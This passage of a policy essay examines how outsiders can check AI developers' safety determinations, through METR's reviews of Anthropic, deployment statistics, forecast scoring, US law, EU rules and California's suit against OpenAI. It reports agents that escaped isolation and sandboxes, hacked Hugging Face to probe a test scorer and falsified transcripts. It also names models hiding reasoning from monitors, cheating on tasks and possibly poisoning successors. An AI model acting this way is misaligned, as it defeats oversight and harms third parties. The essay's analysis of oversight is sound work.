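| Sabotage by Opus 4 and 4.1, October 2025 | The unredacted report, an internal critique, written answers and staff interviews | The model might hide bad aims without spelling them out in its reasoning | METR's significant objections fell from six to three as Anthropic revised the report |
| Sabotage by Opus 4.6, March 2026 | The unredacted report, a draft internal critique and answers to over two dozen questions | The model might recognise tests, and Anthropic had little evidence of the limits of its abilities | METR dropped two significant objections and six minor ones after revisions |
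| Automated research by Opus 4.6, May 2026 | A private supplement, including the staff survey's questions | The survey could not support "very low" | METR dropped one significant objection and one minor one, expecting corrections |
| Automated research by the July models, November 2026 | The private report and extensive internal data | The models might already have crossed Anthropic's threshold | Five days later, Anthropic declared that it had met the threshold, based partly on forecasts |

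In the 2025 review, METR helped uncover something that Anthropic had missed. METR asked Anthropic to confirm a checklist of assumptions, including that it had not penalised the model for writing down suspicious reasoning. A model trained that way might learn to hide its reasoning from monitors. Anthropic first answered that its training had put negligible pressure on the model's reasoning. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated further, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report.

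METR also wanted to check for misrepresentation by interviewing employees who had not seen the company's answers. It completed only one such interview before publication and noticed no substantial inconsistencies. Interviewing one volunteer is a weak check on a company, though few other outsiders have had such an interview.

In the Opus 4.6 review, METR complained that Anthropic had made few falsifiable predictions about which long tasks the model could complete. It also wanted Anthropic to specify, ideally in testable claims, what abilities a model would need for sabotage, but it dropped this second objection after Anthropic revised the report. Anthropic told METR privately that one test of covert sabotage had methodological problems and had probably overstated the model's skill. This made METR slightly less worried about the model, but slightly more worried that Anthropic's other experiments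 contained errors.

METR calls a flaw "critical" if it makes METR significantly disagree with the main conclusion. It found none in the first three reviews. It came closest in May, when it wrote that without outside evidence it would have demanded much more information and might have used the label. It also found that Anthropic had worded the survey in ways that could lead staff to understate the model's abilities. For instance, one heading referred to capabilities "that we don't expect to see" within three months.

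METR's categories measure how well the evidence supports a claim. There is no category for conclusions that no reasonable assessor could have reached.

None of the four reviews overturned one of Anthropic's risk ratings. Anthropic may have been right each time, but the published record would look much the same if METR were reluctant to fall out with a company that gives it access.

The reviews also tend to arrive late. METR began its official review of the February section on automated research on 6 March and published it on 8 May. By then, Anthropic had a newer model, Claude Mythos Preview, and the review did not apply to it. When Anthropic's policy requires an outside review, the company must send the reviewer the report within a week of sending it to the board, and it asks for public comments within 30 days. It hopes eventually to have the review finished before the board and the Trust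 consider the report.

### Who chooses the reviewer and edits the review?

METR does not take payment for these assessments, which removes one obvious conflict of interest. But developers decide whether to give it access, what it may see, and what it may publish.

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes what three researchers learned about the attack on Hugging Face during six days at OpenAI. They found that about 1,200 AI agents had worked out how to exchange messages, although OpenAI had meant to isolate them from one another, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. METR also concluded that the agents seemed to have broken in mainly to understand how a test's automatic scorer worked. OpenAI had reported that they did it to steal the test's solutions, according to The Decoder.

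OpenAI had planned a two-day visit, but it invited the researchers back twice after they raised questions and pointed out gaps in the data. It limited the investigation to a period of less than three weeks and excluded its own inquiry and planned fixes. METR's findings concern what the agents did and why, so they do not settle whether OpenAI followed its framework or whether the unnamed model was Critical.

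The researchers had about 1,300 extremely long transcripts and had to delegate much of the reading to AI agents that they describe as often unreliable. The agents under investigation had also falsified small parts of about 7% of the transcripts that METR evaluated, by disguising the commands they ran.

METR accepted no fee from OpenAI, but it used roughly $400,000 of free computing credits. It also acknowledged that its work depends on good relationships with companies, and that a damaging report might discourage them from inviting investigators in future. METR wrote that this concern influenced its decisions about drafting, editing and redactions, although it stands by its conclusions. Few reviewers are so candid. Any reviewer whom a company can decline to invite back will face the same pressure.

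Developers have also had considerable power over publication. Anthropic could have vetoed METR's reviews of the two Opus 4.6 reports, and it had the same right over the October 2026 review by Jurkovic and colleagues, though it never used it. Under the narrower terms METR describes for the November review, Anthropic could redact non-public information, but METR could disclose that it had done so and whether the missing material was important to the findings. Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative from the accompanying assessment, and METR published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Readers still can't judge the missing evidence, but these disclosures show them how much of the conclusion they have to take on trust.

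Anthropic has set stricter terms for the reviews its policy requires. A reviewing organisation must not have a financial interest in Anthropic, and its reviewers must not have close personal relationships with anyone there. Its success should not depend entirely on AI companies continuing to hire it. Anthropic chooses the reviewer with the Trust's approval. The reviewer must protect confidential information but is otherwise free to publish criticism, including criticism of how Anthropic handled the review.

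More developers will soon face these choices. Stan (2026) reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* that AI companies have agreed to hire external safety auditors by 31 December. If each company selects and pays its own auditor, the auditors will have the same incentive to please their clients that Homewood and colleagues describe.

### How much does a clean record prove?

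A developer might answer critics by saying that it has released many models without a catastrophe. To see how much this proves, suppose that each release independently has the same unknown chance *p* of causing a catastrophe. The chance that *n* releases cause no catastrophe is then (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

The 95% upper bound on *p* is the value at which a clean record would have only a 5% chance. Setting (1 − *p*)ⁿ equal to 0.05 gives a *p* of about 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3. After 100 releases without a catastrophe, the true rate could therefore be as high as 3%. A developer needs about 300 clean releases to support a claim that the rate is under 1%, and about 30,000 to support a claim that it is under one in 10,000.

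No developer has released 300 comparable models. A developer that released ten a year would need 30 years, and the last model would have little in common with the first. Newer models are usually more capable, so the harmlessness of older ones is weaker evidence that they are safe. Some harms would also take time to appear. In its sabotage reports, Anthropic considers whether a model might poison the training data of its successors, and nobody could count a release as harmless until those successors had been in use for a while.

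The developer could try to get a larger sample by counting conversations instead of releases. This would give a smaller rate per conversation, but it wouldn't make the next year any safer. Suppose the developer's models complete 300 million conversations in a year without a catastrophe. The upper bound is then one catastrophe per 100 million conversations. If people have another 300 million conversations the following year, that rate would produce three catastrophes.

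A catastrophe would be much more informative. If a developer had put the chance at one in 10,000 per release and a catastrophe occurred within the first ten releases, its estimate would have implied only about a 0.1% probability of that outcome. Reviewers would have good reason to reject the estimate. They could conclude much less about a label such as "very low", and in either case the evidence would come only after terrible harm to society.

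Uneventful use is better evidence about what a model can do than about whether it has a rare tendency towards sabotage. METR wrote that it would have been less confident about the sabotage risk from Opus 4.6 without several weeks of public deployment in which no major incidents or dramatic new capabilities appeared. This is reasonable, because many users want to get as much work out of a model as they can, and some would probably have publicized it if the model could replace a research team. They would have had no such reason to reveal a rare tendency towards sabotage, and might never have seen it.

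Reviewers can also count smaller incidents, which happen often enough to give useful numbers. While measuring the two models' abilities, METR found 19 runs in which Opus 4.6 cheated on a task and five in which Opus 4.5 did, though differences in METR's methods make the comparison rough. METR recommended that Anthropic increase monitoring coverage of its coding tool, Claude Code, from 10% to nearly 100%. If Anthropic had chosen the monitored sessions at random, it would have had a 90% chance of missing any single bad session.

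METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) extended this approach from one company to four, assessing the risks from AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. The Decoder reports that the report documented dozens of incidents, and that METR wants companies to log such incidents systematically and have the most serious ones investigated in depth. Such records can show whether misbehaviour is becoming more common, but estimating how often a minor incident would turn into a catastrophe still requires judgment.

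### Scoring a developer's forecasts

Reviewers can test forecasts about capabilities much sooner, because the outcome is often known within months. A common measure of accuracy is the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome. The outcome counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't.

Suppose a developer says there is a 20% chance that its next model will pass a certain hacking test, and the model passes. The forecast's score is (0.2 − 1)² = 0.64, where lower is better. A forecast of 80% would have scored (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04. Someone who always says 50% scores 0.25 every time.

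One bad score proves little, since things with a 20% chance happen one time in five. If a developer gave 20 separate events a 20% chance each, about four should happen. If 12 did, bad luck would be an unlikely explanation. The developer would have a record of underestimating its models, and reviewers could take that into account the next time the developer determined that a model was below a threshold.

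Anthropic missed a chance to collect this evidence in its survey about Opus 4.6. Because the lowest answer covered everything below 50%, an employee who put the chance of the model replacing an entry-level researcher at 1% had to give the same answer as one who put it at 49%. If the model did not become a replacement, those forecasts would have Brier scores of 0.0001 and about 0.24, but nobody could tell from the survey who had made which forecast. METR recommended letting staff enter any percentage. In 2025, it had also recommended that Anthropic make more advance predictions about its models' performance.

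Homewood and colleagues describe how a compliance reviewer could use such scores. They imagine a company that has committed to forecasting when its models will reach its thresholds, and grade its process on five levels. At the lowest level, the company makes few or no forecasts. At the fourth, it has defined how it will track their accuracy. At the highest, it consistently matches the best human forecasters, and the reviewer can recalculate its Brier scores. This would let the reviewer assess the quality of the company's judgment without substituting their own.

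A company could still improve its scores by forecasting only easy things, so someone else should choose at least some of the questions. The outcomes must also be clear enough for anyone to check, such as whether a model scored 80% on a test. People could argue for months about whether a model could replace a researcher. Nobody can score the forecasts behind Anthropic's November declaration, because they included no size or date. A developer that predicts capabilities well may still be a poor judge of its safeguards, or of how much risk other people should bear.

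### Judging old decisions with new knowledge

People who know how an event ended tend to overestimate how predictable the outcome was, which is called hindsight bias. In a 1975 experiment, the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff gave people accounts of historical events, such as a nineteenth-century war between the British and the Gurkhas. He told some of them how the events had ended and asked everyone to estimate how likely the different outcomes had been. People generally gave an outcome a higher probability if they had been told it was the true one.

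A reviewer could easily make the same mistake about OpenAI. The July attack on Hugging Face is a good reason to ask what safeguards OpenAI had in July, but GPT-5.3-Codex did not carry out the attack. To decide whether OpenAI's February determination about that model's autonomy was reasonable, a reviewer would have to ignore the attack and look at the proxy tests and expert opinions that OpenAI had in February.

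The bias can also favour developers. If a company releases a model on a weak argument and nothing goes wrong, the argument will look better than it was. METR avoided this by rating the strength of Anthropic's reasoning separately from whether it agreed with the conclusion. A single pass-or-fail verdict would have forced it to approve a poor argument or reject a conclusion it believed. METR also published its original review alongside the one that anticipated Anthropic's corrections, so readers can see what was wrong with the first version.

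Reviewers could write down their opinion of a determination before they look at what happened afterwards. To do this, they need a dated file of what the developer knew when it decided, including the evidence it considered and dismissed. If the developer kept no such file, its staff will have to reconstruct their reasons from memory when they already know the outcome.

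## Can a court or regulator find that a developer's judgment was wrong?

A court can order a company to hand over dated records and its staff to answer questions under oath, which no private reviewer can do. Judges also have long experience reviewing decisions that someone else was entitled to make, and they rarely start by asking what they would have decided themselves.

American courts developed the tests described here for contracts, share offerings and government agencies. A safety framework is usually none of these, so the tests apply to it only by analogy. Suppose a developer releases a model after writing, "In our assessment the risk is low," and a critic thinks the assessment was wrong.

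### Promises that depend on one side's satisfaction

A property developer, Mattei, agreed to buy land in California from Hopper on condition that a broker obtained leases "satisfactory to the purchaser" for his planned shopping centre. Hopper backed out, arguing that Mattei had promised nothing because he could always say that the leases did not satisfy him. In *Mattei v. Hopper* (1958), the California Supreme Court disagreed. It held that Mattei had to judge the leases in good faith, and that this duty made his promise binding.

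Hopper's argument resembled the claim that "when we determine" commits a developer to nothing, and the court's answer is a good reason to doubt that claim. But Mattei and Hopper had a contract, and courts read a duty of good faith into contracts. A developer that publishes a framework usually has no contract with its readers, so they could not sue to enforce such a duty.

If a decision concerns commercial quality or whether a machine works, courts usually ask whether a reasonable person would have been satisfied, as well as whether the decision was honest. In *Morin Building Products v. Baystone Construction* (1983), General Motors had rejected the aluminium walls of its factory because the finish did not look uniform in bright sunlight. The contract gave General Motors the final say on whether the work was acceptable. A federal appeals court still upheld a verdict for the supplier, reasoning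 that the parties had probably not meant to let General Motors reject ordinary factory walls unreasonably.

"The risk is low" sounds like a judgment about whether a machine is fit for use, which favours the reasonableness test. However, the court in *Mattei* required only honesty in judging leases, even though they are a commercial matter, because so many factors determine whether a lease is good. A developer could argue that the risk from a new model also depends on many factors. If a court agreed, the critic would have to prove that the developer did not believe its own assessment.

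### When a stated opinion misleads

Omnicare, which supplied drugs to nursing homes, sold shares in 2005. In the registration statement that American companies file before selling shares to the public, it wrote that it believed its contracts with drug makers were legal. The federal government later sued the company over payments from drug makers, and investors sued over the statement.

In *Omnicare v. Laborers District Council* (2015), the Supreme Court held that a sincere opinion is not an untrue statement of fact just because it turns out to be wrong. A company can still be liable if the opinion contains a false factual claim, or if the company leaves out facts about the basis for the opinion and the omission would mislead a reasonable investor. For example, if a company says it believes its conduct is lawful, investors would expect it to have consulted a lawyer. But the court added that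 a company need not disclose every doubt, such as one junior lawyer's reservations about a practice that six senior lawyers approved.

By this test, "in our assessment the risk is low" would be untrue if the assessors believed the risk was high. The statement could also mislead if they believed the risk was low but had skipped testing that readers would assume an "assessment" included. A developer could probably leave out one tester's objection, but it would be harder to defend leaving out a warning against the release from its whole safety panel.

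When a developer publishes its reasoning, critics have more factual claims to test. For example, Anthropic's summary of its February staff survey was a factual claim, and it was inaccurate. A court would then have to decide whether the error mattered to readers, which is less clear because METR still agreed with the overall rating.

*Omnicare* interpreted a law about registration statements, which system cards and blog posts are not. But Anthropic announced in a prospectus, which is part of a registration statement, that it had met its threshold for automated research, so the case is directly relevant to that determination. Still, the law compensates investors who lose money, so it would not help someone harmed by a model.

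### Decisions that are arbitrary

In 1981, the American road safety agency scrapped a rule that would have required new cars to have airbags or automatic seatbelts. Carmakers had planned to fit belts that drivers could easily detach, and the agency doubted that these would save many lives. In *Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association v. State Farm* (1983), the Supreme Court found the decision arbitrary, because the agency had not considered simply requiring airbags.

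Under the court's test, an agency acts arbitrarily if it ignores an important part of the problem, relies on factors that Congress did not intend it to consider, or gives an explanation that contradicts the evidence. A decision also fails if it is too implausible to be explained by a difference of opinion or by the agency's expertise.

Anthropic's February report might have failed this test because the company barely addressed an important part of the problem, whether Claude Opus 4.6 could dramatically accelerate research. A court that finds an agency's decision arbitrary normally sends it back, and the agency can reach the same conclusion again if it gives better reasons. The test therefore suits a case like this one, where the argument was weak but the conclusion was probably right.

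Judges are more lenient when the science is uncertain. In *Baltimore Gas & Electric v. Natural Resources Defense Council* (1983), the Supreme Court let the nuclear regulator assume, for licensing purposes, that permanently buried waste would release no radiation. The Court said judges should generally be "at [their] most deferential" when an agency makes expert predictions "at the frontiers of science". Developers make a similar argument about testing AI models. But the regulator had explained its assumption on a public record and acknowledged the uncertainty, and anyone affected could challenge it in court. No general law requires a private company to defend its risk assessments in this way.

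### What California's law adds

California went part of the way in the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), usually called SB 53. A large developer now has five main duties:

- **Framework:** It must write, publish, implement and comply with a framework that covers ten topics, including thresholds, safeguards and the risks of using models inside the company.
- **Release reports:** When it deploys a new model, it must publish summaries of its catastrophic risk assessments, their results and the role of any outside evaluators.
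- **Internal use:** It must send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of its assessments of internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule.
- **Incidents:** It must report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days of discovering it, and tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger.
- **Statements:** It must not make a "materially false or misleading" statement about catastrophic risk, how it manages that risk, or whether it complies with its framework.

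Only the Attorney General can bring a case, and can seek up to $1 million for each violation, depending on its severity. The law does not specify how to count violations, so it is unclear whether a developer that leaves out one safeguard for six months has committed one violation or many.

The ban on misleading statements exempts any statement that "was made in good faith and was reasonable under the circumstances". An analysis for the California Assembly lists this exemption among the amendments to the bill, along with a cut in the maximum penalty from $10 million.

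The exception protects a developer only if its claim is defensible and it believes the claim, because the word "and" makes both conditions necessary. Contract law often requires only honesty, but under this exception a sincere belief in an absurd claim is not enough.

This gives the state a way to challenge a judgment-based commitment even if the framework's only standard is "when we determine". Suppose a developer decides that a model is below its threshold for biological weapons and adds no safeguards. It may have kept its promise as written, but when it deploys the model it must publish the results of its risk assessment, which are a statement about catastrophic risk. If that statement is materially false or misleading, the developer can escape a penalty only if it was both honest and reasonable.

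The state would still have to show that the statement was false or misleading, which is hard with an opinion such as "the risk is low". Courts would also have to decide what is "reasonable" for tests that experts disagree about. They could more easily find a determination unreasonable if the developer had ignored its own results than if it had chosen between two defensible readings of them.

The exception also covers only statements, so a developer that fails to follow its own framework has violated the law even if it honestly and reasonably thought it was complying. If the disputed clause in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework was legally binding when the company released GPT-5.3-Codex, a court that agreed with the critics' reading could have found a violation without deciding whether OpenAI was sincere.

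Some commentators worry that the ban on misleading statements will discourage companies from talking about danger. The duty to publish risk assessments limits how much a developer can leave unsaid, and the exception protects those who speak carefully. But the law doesn't stop a cautious legal department from cutting an employee's frank comments from a blog post.

### How would the state find out?

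The Attorney General needs evidence to challenge a developer's determination. Employees who assess or manage the risk of serious incidents are the people most likely to know that a company did not believe its own determination. SB 53 protects these employees if they report a violation to the Attorney General, and it bars contracts that would stop them from doing so. They need only have reasonable cause to believe that the developer has broken the law or created a specific and substantial danger.

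Developers can redact what they publish to protect trade secrets, security and public safety, among other reasons. They must describe and justify each redaction as far as those concerns allow, and keep the redacted information for five years, so an investigator could read the full version of an old risk assessment. This retention requirement covers only material removed from a published document, not a worrying test result that was never included in a draft.

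An earlier version of the bill included a stronger check, yearly independent audits starting in 2030, according to the bill history in CalMatters' *SB 53* (2025). The auditor would have reported whether the developer had "substantially complied" with its safety protocol and sent a summary to the Attorney General. The final law does not require these audits.

California had also considered judging developers by an outside standard. SB 1047, an earlier bill by the same state senator, Scott Wiener, would have required them to take reasonable care to keep their models from posing unreasonable risks of critical harm, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in 2024. According to Latham & Watkins' *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI* (2025), SB 1047 carried larger penalties than SB 53 and obliged developers to take steps against misuse, whereas SB 53 imposes no liability for what others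 do with a model. A court applying SB 1047 could have found a developer's precautions inadequate whatever its framework said, but a court applying SB 53 mostly has to work with the developer's own text.

### New York, Illinois and the European Union

The Carnegie Endowment's *Trust but Verify* (2026) describes the idea behind SB 53 as trusting companies to design their own precautions while giving public bodies the means to check their claims. It says the law has already inspired similar frameworks in New York and Illinois. Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's version, the RAISE Act, in December 2025, and it differs from California's law mostly in speed and penalties. When both were still bills, MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047* noted that New York's gave developers 72 hours to report an incident, while California's gave them 15 days.

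The European Union's AI Act goes further by requiring companies that offer the most capable general-purpose models to assess and mitigate "systemic risks", regardless of what those companies have promised. The voluntary Code of Practice explains one way to meet this duty. Signatories define measurable risk tiers, justify how they decide which risks are acceptable, and send reports on their models to the European Commission's AI Office.

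| | California | New York | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main standard | The developer's own framework, plus a ban on misleading statements | The developer's own framework, plus a ban on false statements | A legal duty to assess and mitigate systemic risk |
| Time to report a serious incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days under the Code, depending on the harm |
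| Who enforces it | The Attorney General | The Attorney General, with a new office in the state's financial regulator | The European Commission |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum European fine would be €600 million. Since August 2026, the Commission has also been able to demand documents, test a model itself or through independent experts, and require a company to reduce a serious risk. It can restrict a model's sale or order its withdrawal. SB 53 gives California no comparable power to test models.

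Suppose again that a developer concludes its model poses a low risk of helping someone make a biological weapon. California's lawyers would look for a misleading statement or a broken promise. The Commission could run its own tests, disagree with the conclusion and order the company to add safeguards, without accusing anyone of dishonesty. The developer's judgment would no longer be final, although the Commission would have to rely on the same immature science and European courts could review its decision.

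European law also has a gap, because the AI Act does not apply to research, testing or development before a company puts a model on the market. Signatories to the Code agree to manage risks throughout a model's life, so a company may have trouble relying on this exemption for a model it later sells. It would have a better argument for an experimental model it never released.

### Why companies keep two documents

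Once a law requires a company to follow its own framework, the company has a reason to choose carefully which document counts as that framework. Anthropic published a Frontier Compliance Framework in December 2025, shortly before SB 53 took effect, and kept its Responsible Scaling Policy as a voluntary document. OpenAI published its Frontier Governance Framework in May 2026.

Part of the explanation is administrative. SB 53 lists ten topics that a framework must cover, and the Code of Practice singles out four risk categories, which match the four in OpenAI's new document. The Preparedness Framework has different categories, so OpenAI would have had to reorganise it to make one document serve both purposes.

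Companies would like fewer overlapping rules. In August 2025, OpenAI (2025) asked California to treat a developer as compliant if it had signed the Code or made a safety agreement with a relevant federal agency. Legislators adopted a much narrower provision that lets the Office of Emergency Services accept compliance with a federal standard in place of California's incident-reporting rules, but only if that standard is at least as strict or substantially equivalent.

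The other part of the explanation is legal risk. When it published the new document, OpenAI wrote that the Preparedness Framework includes "internal practices that go beyond current legal requirements". If those practices are outside the legally binding document, OpenAI can argue that abandoning one of them does not violate SB 53. The company can be more ambitious in its voluntary text because a missed target will not lead to a fine. But readers who heard that California had made safety frameworks binding may not realise that the better-known Preparedness Framework might not be legally binding.

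The state has a decent reply. SB 53 defines a "frontier AI framework" as "documented technical and organizational protocols to manage, assess, and mitigate catastrophic risks". The Preparedness Framework fits that description well, and OpenAI calls it the foundation of its approach. A court might decide that a company cannot exclude a document from the definition by giving a different document a more official title. However, the law refers to "a" framework that the developer publishes, which suggests that the developer can choose which document counts. Courts must also interpret the law liberally to achieve its purposes, which helps the state somewhat.

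Even if OpenAI is right about this, the voluntary document still has legal effects. The ban on misleading statements covers anything a developer says about how it manages catastrophic risk, in any document. If OpenAI falsely claimed to be following the Preparedness Framework, the state could challenge that claim without proving that the framework was binding.

A more serious problem is that the law rewards vague drafting. A developer that writes "we will test every model for 30 days before release" risks a fine if it stops after 29 days, but it would risk much less if it had written "we will test models appropriately." OpenAI's newer framework is already vaguer about cybersecurity safeguards than the Preparedness Framework. *Trust but Verify* treats the required level of detail as one of the choices California must make as it implements the law. If the state accepts very general frameworks,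 companies will have little reason to write precise ones.

### California's suit against OpenAI

California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, sued the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group in San Francisco Superior Court on 16 November 2026. The case concerns the July attack in which OpenAI's models hacked Hugging Face, along with similar incidents. The cover page of the *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's unfair competition law and a public nuisance provision, but not SB 53.

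California's unfair competition law bans "unlawful, unfair or fraudulent" business practices. To show that a practice is fraudulent, the state has to prove that it was likely to deceive people, but not that the company meant to. A public nuisance is a substantial and unreasonable interference with a community's rights, such as its health or safety. Judges have applied the idea to polluted rivers and lead paint. The Florida Attorney General made a similar pair of claims against OpenAI in June 2026, over harm to ChatGPT users.

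These laws matter for judgment-based commitments because neither leaves the final decision to the company. OpenAI could sincerely believe that its precautions were good enough and still lose, because the court would ask what OpenAI's assurances led people to believe and whether the company had unreasonably endangered the public.

Bonta alleges that OpenAI misleadingly assured people that it monitored its models robustly and tested them in sandboxes (isolated computer environments) strong enough to keep them from causing real damage. He says that OpenAI deliberately left out or removed safeguards during experiments, and that for weeks before the attack it ignored or missed signs that its agents had escaped and were misusing other companies' resources. He also says that OpenAI admitted to his office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. OpenAI has yet to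 answer these allegations in court.

Most of OpenAI's assurances concern facts. For example, the company's logs should show whether a monitor covered a test. The state may therefore be able to prove that an assurance was misleading without settling whether any model had reached OpenAI's Critical threshold. "Robust" and "sufficiently fortified" are matters of degree, but an escape lasting days is strong evidence that a sandbox was neither, and a judge does not need a theory of AI risk to understand that evidence.

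Bonta also alleges that OpenAI "failed to comply with its own internal policies". In the introduction to the complaint, he does not name the Preparedness Framework or quote its thresholds. If he later relies on the framework, he could use it as evidence of what OpenAI told the public, without having to prove that it was a binding promise. A court might then have to interpret some of the clauses that OpenAI and its critics dispute, and decide, for example, whether safeguards for internal deployment apply during a test.

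OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri said the suit appeared to single out the company over a challenge that every major AI lab had identified, according to *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026). He pointed to the company's technical and independent reports, its stronger safeguards and a new framework for identifying misaligned behaviour, and said the company would keep working with Bonta's office.

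The point about other companies has some support. According to Johnson (2026), in *California sues OpenAI over AI agents' summer hacking spree*, METR and similar organisations have told Congress that many developers rely mainly on other AI systems or written instructions to control the models they test. If the whole industry works this way, OpenAI may be able to argue that its precautions were reasonable by the standards of the time. That argument would help more against the nuisance claim than against the claim about misleading assurances, because a company can follow normal practice and still describe it inaccurately.

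No court appears to have ruled on the suit by early December. Bonta discussed the suit in his weekly newsletter on 22 November, writing that OpenAI "disregarded red flags", according to The News International's *California Attorney General gives details of lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026).

### Why not SB 53?

Bonta does not appear to have explained publicly why he relied on older laws. One likely reason is that much of SB 53 did not fit what happened. The law treats a loss of control as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or bodily injury. It also covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, but only if this materially increases catastrophic risk and happens outside a test designed to elicit such behaviour. In September, Pho (2026) reported in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* that the state had said the Hugging Face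 attack did not meet the reporting threshold. The Assembly analysis shows that legislators had narrowed some of these categories to incidents that cause harm.

This explains why OpenAI did not have to report the attack, but not why Bonta left out a claim that OpenAI had broken its own framework, since the law requires no injury for that claim. He would have had to prove, however, that OpenAI breached a document that leaves many of the decisions to OpenAI. By claiming that the company's assurances were misleading, he could choose its most definite statements from anywhere, including its marketing.

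The remedies also differ. SB 53's only remedy against a developer that breaks its framework is a civil penalty. Boone reports that Bonta wants the court to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from the conduct he calls risky. He can ask for this because SB 53 expressly preserves remedies under other laws. He may still use SB 53 in the case, since a violation of another statute can count as an "unlawful" practice under the unfair competition law.

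In August, OpenAI itself proposed extending SB 53 to models that are still in training or evaluation (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). Developers would have to monitor those models for conduct that could bypass another organisation's security and compromise its confidential information. This would probably cover the Hugging Face attack, but it might not cover a model that broke out of its sandbox without attacking anyone, even though the developer would have just as much reason to doubt its safeguards.

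### What the lawsuit could uncover

Attorney General Bonta has the power to demand records but has not yet obtained many. He alleges that OpenAI answered his subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders, and refused to give details of every incident it knew about. OpenAI's spokesperson says the company has engaged constructively with his office. If the case goes ahead, each side can ask the judge to order the other to produce documents, and a party that disobeys such an order can face penalties.

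Those documents might show whether anyone at OpenAI had assessed the unnamed model that took part in the attack, which outsiders could not determine in July. An email calling the model Critical would be evidence that OpenAI had determined or suspected that it was Critical without announcing it. A dated report placing the model below the threshold would support the company. The public might see neither, because the parties could settle before a trial or persuade the judge to keep sensitive records sealed.

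Other investigations could produce evidence. *Rob Bonta* (Cheng, 2026) reported in September that the Attorney General's staff were "looking very closely" at Anthropic as well as OpenAI. In October, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the American consumer protection agency, confirmed that it had subpoenaed both companies, and it later demanded testimony from Anthropic's executives. In early December, Bloomberg reported that the European Commission was planning formal investigations of both. The FTC, like Bonta, can ask whether the companies misled people about their precautions, and the European Commission can also ask whether those precautions were good enough.

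## How could a commitment keep discretion and still be breakable?

If courts or regulators obtain the companies' files, what they can prove will depend partly on what each company had promised to write down and by when. Little in those files could show that a company had broken a bare promise to use good judgment. But a company can keep the decision for itself and still make promises about it that leave evidence, such as a date, a signature or a published reason.

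### Defaults with published exceptions

Suppose a framework required certain safeguards for every model above a given test score, unless the company published its reasons for omitting them before the model's release. A critic could prove a breach by showing that the safeguards were missing and that the company had not published its reasons in time. The company could still decide that the score was misleading. Under such a clause, xAI could have argued that its limit on lying did not suit a coding model, but it would have had to publish that argument before the release.

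METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a template based mainly on the European Code of Practice, contains a similar default. It presumes that a model has reached the biological threshold if it performs about as well on the relevant tests as Claude Opus 4, ChatGPT Agent or Gemini 2.5 Deep Think. The developers of those three models all took precautions because the models might have crossed similar thresholds. A company can rebut the presumption with better evidence, such as a laboratory study. METR says the template does not necessarily represent its view of an ideal framework.

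The main drawback of a default is false alarms, since some harmless models will score highly. A company could evade the default by choosing a test that few models would trigger, or by publishing the same sentence about flawed tests every time. Stock reasons would be harder to use if the company also had to name the evidence that would change its mind.

*Towards Enforceable Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Ayobami, 2025) proposes that regulators write the triggers. Regulators would replace terms such as "significant uplift" with lists of things a model can do, and attach a required action to each risk level, so a company could no longer say that it "may" pause. One example is a model that can fully automate the work of an entry-level remote researcher at Anthropic. Anthropic struggled to determine whether Claude Opus 4.6 met this test. Concrete examples leave less room for dispute, but someone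 still has to judge whether a model can do what they describe.

### Deadlines for determinations

A company can avoid many duties by never reaching a decision, as may have happened with OpenAI's unnamed model in July. If the framework sets a deadline for the decision, failing to decide by then is a breach.

Version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy came close to this. Anthropic promised full testing once a model was notably more capable than the last one it had fully tested, which could mean a fourfold increase in effective compute or six months of accumulated improvements. It would then "ideally" decide within "about a month", and those qualifications made the deadline hard to enforce. METR revised its template in November 2025 to include lighter tests at each doubling of effective compute. Over a sixteenfold increase, a company following the template would run four rounds of these lighter tests,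 compared with two rounds of full testing under Anthropic's fourfold rule.

Deadlines can produce hurried work. Anthropic found that its original three-month cycle forced staff to prioritize frequent tests over better ones. A company could also meet a deadline by announcing on the last day that its results were inconclusive. To prevent this, the framework could require the stricter safeguards by default until the company reaches a finding.

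Temporary measures also need an end date. Under version 2.2 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer could approve interim protections if the full ones were not ready. The interim measures had to provide the same level of assurance, but the policy did not limit how long they could last. A commenter on *Anthropic's updated Responsible Scaling Policy* thought the provision for interim measures seemed to permit "more or less indefinite deployment".

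### Named decision-makers and recorded dissent

When a company names the person who decides, as OpenAI does, an investigator knows whose belief to examine. OpenAI also promises to document the Safety Advisory Group's decisions and reasoning. Employees can request a summary of the group's recommendation, but OpenAI does not promise to tell the public when leadership rejects a recommendation.

A firmer clause would require the decision-maker to sign a dated statement, attach each adviser's recommendation and publish how many advisers disagreed. A missing statement would itself be a breach. Dissent could help show that the decision was insincere or unreasonable, though it wouldn't prove that the decision was wrong.

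Advisers may write less frankly if they expect a court to read their words. A chief executive could also appoint agreeable people, or settle disagreements in conversation before anyone writes them down. *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* describes the Delphi study, a method that could help. Experts record their grades and reasons separately, discuss them, and can then revise them. If a safety panel worked this way, the file would preserve each member's first opinion.

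### An outside interpreter

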